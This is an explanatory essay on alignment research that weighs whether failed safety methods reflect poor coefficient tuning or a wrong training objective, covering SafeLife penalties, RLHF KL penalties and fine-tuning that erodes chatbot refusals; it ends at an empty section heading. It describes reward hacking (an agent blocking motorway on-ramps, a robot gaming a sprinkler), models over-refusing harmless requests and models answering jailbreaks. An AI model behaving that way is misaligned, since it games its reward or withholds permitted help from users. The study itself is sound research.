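# Telling tuning failures apart from wrong objectives in alignment experiments

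## How a safety method can fail, and what its settings do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers want. Researchers often add a safety method to a model's training, such as a penalty for damage the model causes on the way to its goal, and then measure whether the trained model behaves better. Nearly every such method contains numbers that somebody has to choose, and the results can depend heavily on the choice. So when a method behaves badly, the researchers may have chosen the numbers badly, or the method may pursue the wrong thing, in which case no numbers will help. More training runs can help find better numbers, but a method that pursues the wrong thing needs to be replaced. Running it again will waste money or, worse, turn up a setting at which the fault doesn't show.

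A small experiment in SafeLife, a test environment modelled on Conway's Game of Life, shows how the dispute arises. An agent moves around a grid of cell patterns and earns reward for jobs such as removing certain patterns. As a side effect, it can wreck others. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep, meaning a set of training runs that differ only in the value of one or more settings. The setting here was λ, which determines how much reward the agent loses for each unit of side effects. While λ was small, its value made little difference to safety or performance. Performance fell quickly above roughly 0.35, and at slightly higher values side effects dropped to almost nothing because the agents had stopped doing the job. Between those two points, both safety and performance were poor.

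That curve could mean that nobody has explored the transition finely enough, in which case it might help to try more values around 0.35, train for longer or raise λ gradually. It could also mean that the penalty, at any strength, failed to make careful work the most rewarding thing to do. Weights & Biases leaned towards the second reading and called for new techniques. Its results on another SafeLife task, walking to an exit, also suggest this reading. Agents could cross either a fragile region or a robust one, and no value of λ reliably taught them to take the robust one. But a curve of scores against λ is not enough to show which reading is right, since several quite different faults produce the same curve.

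### Goal, objective, optimiser and code

When OpenAI presented its Safety Gym environments in 2019, it used the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. It helps to distinguish four things in this example. The *intended goal* is what the designers want from the car, here prompt trips and no crashes, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The *written objective* is the formula that training maximises, here the pay minus the fine times the number of collisions. The *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts the car's behaviour to raise that figure, here reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. The *code* is what the computer executes, which may not match the formula in the designers' notes.

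If the reward per trip is high enough, reckless driving scores higher than careful driving, even after penalties. If the car then drives recklessly, its optimiser and code are working correctly, but the reward formula doesn't match the intended goal.

Such gaps are common because designers rarely have a formula for what they want. They use a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines precisely when a proxy looks reasonable: it must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a *base policy* produces. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, and the base policy is the agent's policy before the training in question, or some other natural reference such as ordinary human driving. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of everyone's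 total commute time, and the proxy is average vehicle speed. With ordinary drivers, the two rise and fall together. However, an agent that maximised average speed learned to park its cars across the motorway on-ramps, so that the motorway flowed freely while the queue behind the ramp never moved. Its true reward was about −57,000, against about −2,300 for the base policy.

This is *reward hacking*, in which optimisation raises the proxy reward but undermines the intended goal. Laidlaw and colleagues are stricter and count only cases in which the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. This usefully excludes results that are merely mediocre.

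### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The same ideas appear in the standard recipe for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores, with a brake that stops it from wandering too far from where it began. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that achieves

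$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, the first term is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the brake. The brake itself is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}$$

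For example, a question might have two possible answers, one flattering and one plain. The base policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the trained policy gives the flattering one with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which with natural logarithms is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37. If the trained policy had kept both probabilities at 0.5, the divergence would be zero. The result also depends on the order of the policies, and putting the base policy first gives 0.51.

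Now suppose the reward model gives a reward of 1 for flattery and 0 for the plain answer. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives an exact solution for the best policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). The best policy flatters 52% of the time at β = 10, 73% of the time at β = 1, and practically always at β = 0.1. This calculation doesn't involve an optimiser, so the three policies differ because each value of β defines a different formula to maximise.

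Whether a low β harms safety depends on what the reward encourages. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained models with a reward meant to encourage safe answers, and the lowest β, 0.0001, gave the highest safety score, 99.7%. But the model lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one, apparently because it had overfitted to refusing. At β = 0.005, general ability was at its best and the safety score was still 98.3%.

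The reward can differ from the goal before anyone chooses β. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an early use of the recipe, the researchers wanted good summaries and told their labellers to mark down inaccuracy. The labellers worked fast and favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the article, so the model learned to copy. On one set of news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, against 96.7% in summaries written by people. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 of its summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 for the untrained model. Unlike the labellers, the researchers still preferred the human summaries.

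### Four diagnoses

With the layers separate, the complaint that a method "doesn't work" splits into four claims.

A **tuning failure** is bad behaviour that disappears at another setting of the same method. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, rewards counselling skill and subtracts a penalty λ for safety violations. The violation rate fell from 0.43 at λ = 0 to 0.13 at λ = 0.1, and the chatbots kept their gains in skill. Rejecting the whole approach based only on the run at λ = 0 would have been a mistake.

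An **optimisation failure** occurs when training ends at a solution that scores worse on the written objective than a known better one. The objective ranks the two solutions correctly, but the optimiser fails to reach the better one. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a common way for this to happen. Much current training lets a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all four attempts at fixing a software bug fail the test, all four earn zero, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from them. A working fix would have scored higher, but on a hard task the model may never find one.

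In a **coding error**, the code computes a different formula from the one on paper. The best-known case is also from OpenAI's 2019 work, where a code change accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model still wrote fluent English but learned to produce the text that labellers rated lowest, which was sexually explicit. Training continued overnight while the researchers slept.

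Less obvious errors are probably more common. The KL divergence of a language model is too large a sum to compute exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects then differentiate the estimate in a way that gives the wrong gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). With the simplest estimate, this gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. With a popular alternative, the program penalises the divergence with the two policies swapped. Training still converges without crashing, but to the optimum of the wrong objective. For the flattery example at β = 0.1, that optimum is 95% flattery, while the intended formula's is above 99.99%.

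Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the zero-average version on two language models, with β between 0.05 and 1. In theory, all of these values should behave like no penalty. Some runs became unstable, presumably from the added noise, and the stable ones performed about as well as training without a penalty. A researcher who sweeps β with this code will find that no value helps, and may wrongly conclude that KL penalties are useless.

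The most serious verdict is a **wrong objective**. It applies to a *family* of objectives, which is all the written objectives that one formula yields as its coefficients vary within a stated range. The family's *working range* is the set of coefficients at which the method is both safe enough and useful enough, by a standard stated in advance. The objective is wrong if the working range is empty even with perfect optimisation.

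A verdict on a safety method is meaningful only if it specifies both the family of objectives being judged and the standard they must meet. In a toy garden used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a robot should water tomatoes, but it also collects reward for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato appears watered. A robot trained on that proxy reward alone got a true score of 2.35, well below the base policy's 5.86. With a KL penalty added, at the best strength they tried, it scored 6.33. If the standard is beating the base policy, then the proxy alone fails, but the family of proxy plus KL penalty succeeds at one strength or more. A stricter standard could still rule out the whole family. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the same kind of penalty did not beat the base policy even at its best strength, scoring −73,400 against −72,600.

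A method can have both a tuning failure and a wrong objective. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the environment, tried a simple penalty for any departure from the grid's starting state. The penalty fluctuated so much that it drowned out the reward, which is an optimisation problem. It also gave agents an incentive to undo changes that would have happened naturally, so an agent beside a generator of new patterns would do best to destroy the generator. Better optimisation would have fixed the noise, but it would also have made agents more efficient at this destruction.

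### Coefficients and optimisation settings

Researchers tend to call every number they choose by hand a hyperparameter, but two kinds need to be distinguished here. A *coefficient*, such as λ, β or the collision fine, is a number in the written objective that weights one term against another. An *optimisation setting*, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how well training optimises the written objective without changing the objective itself.

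A coefficient in the objective, such as λ, determines which problem training solves, while an optimisation setting, such as the learning rate, affects only how well training solves it. One way to tell the two kinds of setting apart is to imagine a perfect optimiser with unlimited time. Changing the learning rate would not change the best score it can reach, but changing λ may lead it to a different solution.

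Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this distinction in *Position* and illustrate each side with an experiment. They trained a two-class classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They first added a penalty with a fixed coefficient and tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude. None landed on 70%. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, rising to 54% at a coefficient of 1, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Then they let the coefficient adjust itself during training, increasing while the model violated the requirement and decreasing when the model exceeded it. They now had to choose only the speed of that adjustment, which is an optimisation setting. Of the same 20 values, 15 landed on 70%. The other five were optimisation failures, because they were so small that the coefficient could not grow enough before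 training ended. The successful runs reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed penalty that met the requirement.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep might well find a fixed coefficient that works, somewhere between 1 and 2.15. Their result therefore shows that a good coefficient can be easy to miss, not that none exists. They write that a poor coefficient means solving the wrong problem, which is true of that one coefficient. But the objective itself is wrong only if every coefficient gives the wrong problem, so if a neighbouring value gives the right one, the fault is still a tuning failure. They also warn that lowering a safety penalty can mislead colleagues, because it relaxes the safety requirement but "can pass for hyperparameter tuning".

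The distinction is harder to draw in practice because a coefficient can also make a formula harder to optimise. In *TherapyGym*, the penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often drove the total reward below zero early on and destabilised training, so those runs provide little evidence of what the formula with λ = 1.0 would favour if training had been stable.

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty C from the reward of any unsafe answer. By their formula, the ideal policy can only get safer as C rises. They tested values of C from 5 to 50 on a small language model. Low values barely improved safety and C = 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards the results got worse, and the extra caution made the model no more harmless. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to a penalty too strong for the helpfulness signal, but they also report that a large C makes the gradients explode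 or vanish. Since the ideal policy would not have become less safe, optimisation problems probably caused at least part of the drop.

### Three actions and two meters

In a toy example with no optimiser or code, an agent picks whichever of three options has the highest task value minus λ times measured harm. Action A, the one the designers want, does useful work with little harm (task value 8, measured harm 1). Action B gets more done but does real damage (task value 10, measured harm 4). Doing nothing has task value 0 and measured harm 0.

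A scores 8 − λ and B scores 10 − 4λ. A beats B when 8 − λ > 10 − 4λ, which means λ > 2/3, and A beats doing nothing when λ < 8. So the working range is from 2/3 to 8. An agent that picks B because λ is below this range, or does nothing because λ is above it, has a tuning failure.

Now suppose B does as much damage as before, but most of it happens where the sensor does not reach, so the measured harm is only 0.5. B now scores 10 − 0.5λ. Its lead over A is 2 + 0.5λ, which is positive at every λ and grows with the penalty, because the measured harm is greater for the careful action than for the destructive one. Once λ passes 20, B's score falls below zero and the agent does nothing. The agent does not choose A at any λ, so the working range is empty and the objective is wrong.

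| λ | Score of A | Score of B, accurate meter | Agent picks | Score of B, faulty meter | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 | B | 9.95 | B |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | A | 8.5 | B |
| 30 | −22 | −110 | nothing | −5 | nothing |

Someone who tries only λ = 0.1 and λ = 30 sees harm at the low value and paralysis at the high one, whichever meter is installed. The optimist will propose a value in the middle and the pessimist will propose a new meter, and on those two runs neither has any evidence against the other. (An accurate meter is no guarantee either, since a weighted sum can skip over a good compromise at every weight.)

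Published work has many examples of such extremes. According to *CSPO* (2026), penalty methods often need large, problem-specific coefficients, which can make agents overly conservative. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found that a high fixed penalty enforced safety strongly but also penalized borderline but safe answers, making the model substantially less helpful. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gave safety and over-refusal roughly equal weight in early experiments, and the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with dangerous ones. Weighting safety much more heavily fixed this.

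Li and Shi deliberately tested both extremes. They trained agents on customer-service and system-administration tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents with a reward for success and no penalty learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. In a separate test, agents with a penalty and no reward for success ended with zero success in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Combining reward and penalty gave high success with almost no violations, but the version that worked reliably also rewarded agents for following a rule, showed them a few examples of compliant behaviour, and phased out the extra signals once they complied. Without the extra rewards and examples, the results were unreliable. This is evidence that a similar formula worked, but not that the original formula would have done as well with an intermediate λ.

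Researchers' diagnosis of a failure is sometimes open to challenge. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained models of several sizes using only the verdicts of a guard model, a classifier that flags harmful text, with no reward for being helpful. The small model ended up refusing almost everything. The paper attributes this to the model lacking the capacity to optimise the reward, which would make it an optimisation failure. But if the guard model rates refusals as safe, refusing everything would earn close to the best available score, and the small model may have optimised its reward well. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the scores of the small model's refusals and the larger models' answers on that same reward.

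## The case for blaming the tuning

When a safety method fails a test, its defenders can answer that the testers chose bad settings. This may sound like an excuse, but there is a serious argument behind it:

1. The outcome of training depends heavily on the settings.
2. Critics of a method seldom tune it as hard as its inventors would.
3. Many reported defects disappeared once somebody did.
4. A failure at a few settings is therefore weak evidence against the objective.

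A failure in a hasty test is weak evidence that the objective is wrong. Suppose the test would miss a method's working range nine times out of ten. A method without a working range would fail the same test every time. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely and then sees a failure should raise the probability of a wrong objective from 50% to only 53%. If the test were thorough enough to miss a working range just one time in ten, the same failure would raise it to 91%.

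Results depend on settings. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients, and all of them missed a target that probably lay between two of them. There is also reason to doubt that critics tune thoroughly, since tuning takes computing time and researchers presenting a new method gain little by using that time on the old one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that researchers usually run safety experiments of this kind once, at one fixed setting, because of the computing time required. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) looked at the original tests of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for keeping a model safe while it learns a new task. The two sets of tests used different learning rates, lengths of training, harmful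 questions and judges, so it is hard to tell from their results which method is better.

### How Adam lost and then drew level

The best-documented reversal comes from outside AI safety. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers, using each to train the image-recognition network VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Heavy ball adds momentum from earlier steps, and Adam also adapts the step size for each parameter.

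Cooper and colleagues first followed the original design. They searched a grid of learning rates, each double the last, and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Adam came out with lower test accuracy than both rivals, and the difference was statistically significant. Then they also searched a setting called ε, which most people never touch. Leaving out some small corrections, Adam changes a parameter θ by

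$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The ε is there to prevent division by zero, and its usual value is 0.00000001. Once Cooper and colleagues tuned it, all three optimisers performed about equally well.

The significance test didn't reveal the problem because it measured only how much the results varied by chance at the settings the researchers had searched. Extending it to settings outside the search is hard because researchers don't draw their search ranges at random from a known distribution.

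A follow-up experiment makes this example less helpful to the defenders. Cooper and colleagues kept raising ε until Adam's performance began to suffer, and settled on a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². At those values √v is negligible beside ε, so Adam divides every parameter's step by practically the same number and amounts to SGD with momentum. Adam does match SGD at some setting, but it does so by no longer adapting its steps to each parameter. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about whether adaptive steps are a good idea than the headline suggests.

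### The demon and the defended search

A researcher can conclude that one algorithm is better than another after searching one range of settings, and that it isn't after searching a different range. Cooper and colleagues call this general problem *hyperparameter deception*, though it can happen without any dishonesty. Alignment research has had similar reversals, in which better tuning overturned unfavorable results for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and narrowed the gaps between methods that train directly on preferences.

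To work out how to keep tuning from misleading researchers, Cooper and colleagues borrowed Descartes' imaginary demon, which deceived him about everything. Their demon runs the experiments. It chooses the search ranges and seeds, repeats runs as often as it likes, deletes any records it dislikes and hands over the rest. Its only limits are that it can't rig the random number generator and must work within a time budget t. The demon represents the worst possible outcome of choices that real researchers make by habit or accident.

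A way of drawing conclusions is safe from the demon if the following holds for every claim p:

$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t\,B\,p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t\,B\,\neg p)$$

Here B means "we conclude that" and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time t". In words, the demon must not be able to choose whether we believe p or not-p. This suggests that a sceptical reader should accept p only if the results support it and no demon could have produced results supporting not-p within time t. A reader who follows this rule will often conclude nothing, but the demon can't steer them to whichever side it likes.

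The rule is hard to apply directly, since it requires knowing everything the demon could do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version for random search. The researcher draws settings at random, runs K × R trials and divides them into R groups of K. Each group is then treated as a separate experiment, and the researcher accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe from the demon if

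$$R\;\geq\;\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ from one another. Against a demon with four times as much time, the researcher needs only twice as many groups. Loosening γ costs far more. With ten trials per group, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the required number of groups by about 90, and with no limit on γ there is no guarantee at all.

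When Cooper and colleagues returned to the optimisers, they used a looser version of their defence. They ran 200 trials of each optimiser, drew 10,000 random subsamples and took a majority verdict from each. In about 79% of the subsamples, the verdict was that SGD did not beat Adam, and in 83% it was that heavy ball did not. Both conclusions would pass a 75% agreement threshold but fail a 90% one, so the reversal is less certain than the second grid search suggested. The defence also guards only against contradictory conclusions, so it can still allow a conclusion that is consistent but false.

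The paper's most useful advice for critics of safety methods is to explain how they chose the search range and to widen it until performance starts to get worse. A critic who stops while the method is still improving does not know how well it can perform.

### Does harmless fine-tuning have to erode safety?

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Their customers often then *fine-tune* the chatbot, or train it further on examples of the work they want it to do. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning weakens the refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from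 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a similar effect.

For Llama-2, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each training step). They also tried a higher learning rate with smaller batches, and found that this generally did more damage. But that experiment tested only settings more aggressive than the official ones. If large steps make the erosion worse, smaller steps might prevent much of it.

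Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* by varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and *gradient accumulation*, which combines several batches into one step. They trained for longer at low learning rates so that a model would not look safe merely because it had learned less. With Dolly, the rate of unsafe answers on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.96% to 4.62%, and the instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. With Alpaca, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the instruction-following score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

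Their explanation is that a model's refusals are more fragile than its general usefulness. When they added random noise to the parameters of a trained model, the refusals disappeared while the model was still fairly useful. A large or erratic training step could do the same. They therefore also tried keeping a running average of the parameters that began with the original model, which reduced unsafe answers to 2.70% with Dolly and 3.08% with Alpaca. (Safety is not always the first thing to suffer. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher learning rate slightly lowered the safety of a model already trained to resist forgetting, but greatly lowered its helpfulness.)

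Newer work on forgetting in general supports the defenders. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) introduces a schedule that takes smaller steps on batches with high loss. The schedule reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with equal accuracy on the new task, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Earlier papers had blamed forgetting on ordinary fine-tuning itself, because it uses answers written by someone else, and had recommended methods in which the model learns from its own attempts. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reproduced one of these papers' comparisons, in which a model learns to use software tools, and found a gentler setting for ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.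 A researcher who tuned only for the new task would have picked the more forgetful model and might then have blamed the method for the forgetting.

The main experiments include refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But these are only two of the nine categories averaged together, so the average could be good even if safety got worse.

### What tuning did not fix

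Kim and colleagues' results look less complete on other tests. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Dolly.

| Test | Ordinary settings | Best tuned settings | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, plain harmful requests | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.50% |
| Unsafe answers, jailbreak prompts | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% |
| Toxic continuations | 5.66% | 6.37% | 3.07% |
| Score on harmless prompts (higher is better) | 80.48 | 74.76 | 80.00 |

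Tuning removed most of the unsafe answers to plain requests but only a small share of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks, and the model got worse at handling harmless prompts. Two other small models also improved a great deal on plain requests without becoming safe. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3.

A more basic objection is that the written objective in these experiments is to reproduce the answers in Dolly or Alpaca, and it contains nothing about refusing dangerous requests. Many different models could reproduce those answers about equally well, and the objective doesn't favor the ones that would still refuse. The learning rate helps determine which of these models training produces. If the unsafe answers go away at a lower learning rate, they are by definition a tuning failure. But a critic can fairly reply that the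 objective left out half of the intended goal and that gentle training only limited the consequences.

If that is right, putting safety into the training should work better than tuning alone, and some evidence suggests it does. Kim and colleagues tested A-GEM, which stores safety examples and adjusts any update that would make the model worse on them. Unsafe answers fell to 0.58% with Dolly, though the instruction score dropped to 3.81, well below the tuned model's 4.89. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), 66.0% of attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics. A-GEM and a similar method brought this below 2% and reduced performance by less than two points. Here too, a better-tuned baseline might have started well below 66%.

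Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, studied what such an objective can achieve when the optimiser is perfect. Training minimises the error on the new task plus λ times the error on a set of safety examples, which may differ from the examples in the model's original safety training. They prove that the loss of safety is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, plus terms for the mismatch between the new safety examples and the original ones. Raising λ does not shrink the mismatch terms. The shortfall on the new task, meanwhile, obeys

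$$G_{\text{task}}\;\leq\;\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}}\hat{D}(x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D̂(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the answers to x differ between the two datasets.

These formulas give an upper bound on the damage but don't prove that any must occur. If the two datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero, and a perfect optimiser loses nothing on the new task however large λ is. In this theory, good safety examples and a large λ give the defenders the working range they are looking for. The conflict is unavoidable only where the datasets pair the same prompt with different answers, such as a refusal in the safety data and a full reply in the task data, because no setting will make one model match both.

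Chen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. With λ between 0.1 and 0.9, models that did better on the task retained less of the earlier training, and the shortfall on the task was smallest for code, whose prompts overlapped least with the safety data. But the "safety" data were general instructions, so the experiments provide little evidence about refusals in particular. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) objects to the weighted sum itself, arguing that training should limit how often safety gets worse instead of averaging the safety error.

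### Noise, data and judges

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. At the extreme, a small Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending only on the seed. That nine-point spread is nearly as large as the improvement Kim and colleagues got from tuning, and their tables give a single figure for each setting. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the spread does not apply directly to Kim and colleagues' results. But anyone who tries many settings and reports the safest will report some lucky runs along with the good settings.

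When Fraser and colleagues trained the open models on the original Dolly and Alpaca answers, compliance still rose well above its starting level in every case, so noise can't explain the erosion. But they did not test Kim and colleagues' claim, because they used only one learning rate.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of the data matters by having the small Llama model write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuning it on those answers. The same procedure did far less harm with this data. Kim and colleagues found similarly little harm when they fine-tuned on Orca, a third harmless collection, with unsafe answers at 0% for 15,000 examples and 0.19% for 50,000. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the damage comes mainly from the content or format of the data. Someone who blames the tuning could answer that a model already finds its own answers likely,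 so training on them barely moves its parameters, and a low learning rate also keeps those movements small. Fraser and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, but measuring how far the parameters moved in each case would help.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and measured both safety and task performance after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. By the end, the two larger models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and one of the smaller ones was safer. Accuracy was also usually highest at the end, so a developer who trained for the best accuracy would often have avoided the worst of the safety loss.

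Fraser and colleagues had found the opposite, with compliance rising or staying high as training went on. Part of this difference may come from what each group measured. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted how often a classifier judged the answer harmful. When Vishnubhotla's group applied both measures to the small Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on school mathematics, a larger Llama model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

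A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions had a harmfulness rate of 48.74% because it had learned to answer almost everything with a single letter, which the classifier often marked as unsafe. This was not a safety failure, and no adjustment to a safety penalty would have fixed it.

The same experiments show how a careless choice of settings can make a safety method look bad. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to the larger Llama model on school mathematics. The safest version gave harmful answers 2.50% of the time but got only 49.73% of the problems right, against 68.46% without SafeLoRA. Another version got 67.78% right with 3.18% harmful answers. A critic who saw only the safest version would report that SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by 19 points, even though the other version achieved most of the safety benefit and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

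### When "tune it better" can't be wrong

Blaming the tuning is a strong reply to critics who have barely searched for good settings. Its weakness is that it works equally well against critics who have searched for years, because each failed run rules out only the setting it used. A defender of the objective can always claim that a good setting exists and propose another learning rate, a longer schedule or a finer grid.

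Without a standard for usefulness, the claim is also trivially true. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a learning rate of zero causes no forgetting, because the model learns nothing. And if the settings have no limits, tuning can turn the method into a different one, as it did with Adam. Kim and colleagues present parameter averaging as a new technique, but a defender of ordinary fine-tuning could call it one more setting, and then say the same of stored safety examples, until "the method" included every remedy proposed for it.

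Cooper and colleagues avoid this trap by giving the demon a budget and restricting the ranges it may search. They consider an unlimited budget unrealistic, and it is unrealistic for a defender too. Kim and colleagues concede that finding good settings by trial and error takes a lot of resources, and a setting that nobody has the resources to find will not protect anyone. Their best tuned model still gave unsafe answers to 48.85% of the jailbreak prompts. A defender who has not said in advance how far to search and what result would count as failure can respond to that figure, or any other, by asking for more tuning.

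## The case for blaming the objective

Critics can accept that a hasty test proves little and still object to searching for a better setting, since the search helps only if the family of objectives contains a good one. They argue that if the formula leaves out something people value, perfect optimisation will sacrifice it at every setting. They also distrust searches that appear to succeed. When a developer picks a setting by checking results against the intended goal, the checking may explain the success better than the objective does. A developer who weakens a safety penalty may also be lowering the standard while appearing to tune the method.

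### What the formula leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of the main claim. They illustrate it with a recommender system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system's value to the designers is the sum of its scores on all four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and quality in the written objective.

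Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. These scores use the whole limit (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and have a total value of 16. The table shows where perfect optimisation ends for three weightings of revenue against quality.

| Revenue : quality | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
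| 1 : 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 3 : 1 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 12.65 |
| 10 : 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 10.95 |

No weighting ends above 14.14, so all of them leave the designers worse off than at the start. The best possible state, with every score at 5 and a total of 20, is not the optimum for any weighting.

The general result assumes that the designers' value rises with every attribute, that the written objective rises with some attributes and ignores the rest, that all attributes draw on a shared limit, and that the optimiser eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score available. Suppose training settled at a state where an ignored attribute was still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed capacity to raise a measured one, and score higher, so it had not finished. Therefore, wherever training settles, every ignored attribute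 is at its minimum. This reasoning doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers every positive weighting and even formulas that are not weighted sums.

It doesn't yet prove any harm. If the recommender had started with all four scores at 2, for a total of 8, then ending at 14.14 would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem concerns how low the ignored attributes can go. Write s for the state of the world, U(s) for its value to the designers and C(s) ≤ 0 for the shared limit. The condition is that for every level of value u, the set

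$$\{\,s : C(s)\leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\geq u\,\}$$

is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then whatever level u anyone names, a low enough minimum for a single ignored attribute guarantees that optimisation will push value down to u or below. If it doesn't hold, there is at least one incomplete objective without that guarantee.

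A smaller example shows how much value can be lost for a small gain in the written objective. Suppose the value is a + b, the limit is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, both attributes start at 0, and the written objective is a alone. Lowering b allows a to rise, but never above about 0.69. Optimisation therefore ends at a total value of −4.31 if the minimum for b is −5, and −9.31 if the minimum is −10.

### The assumption a defender would deny

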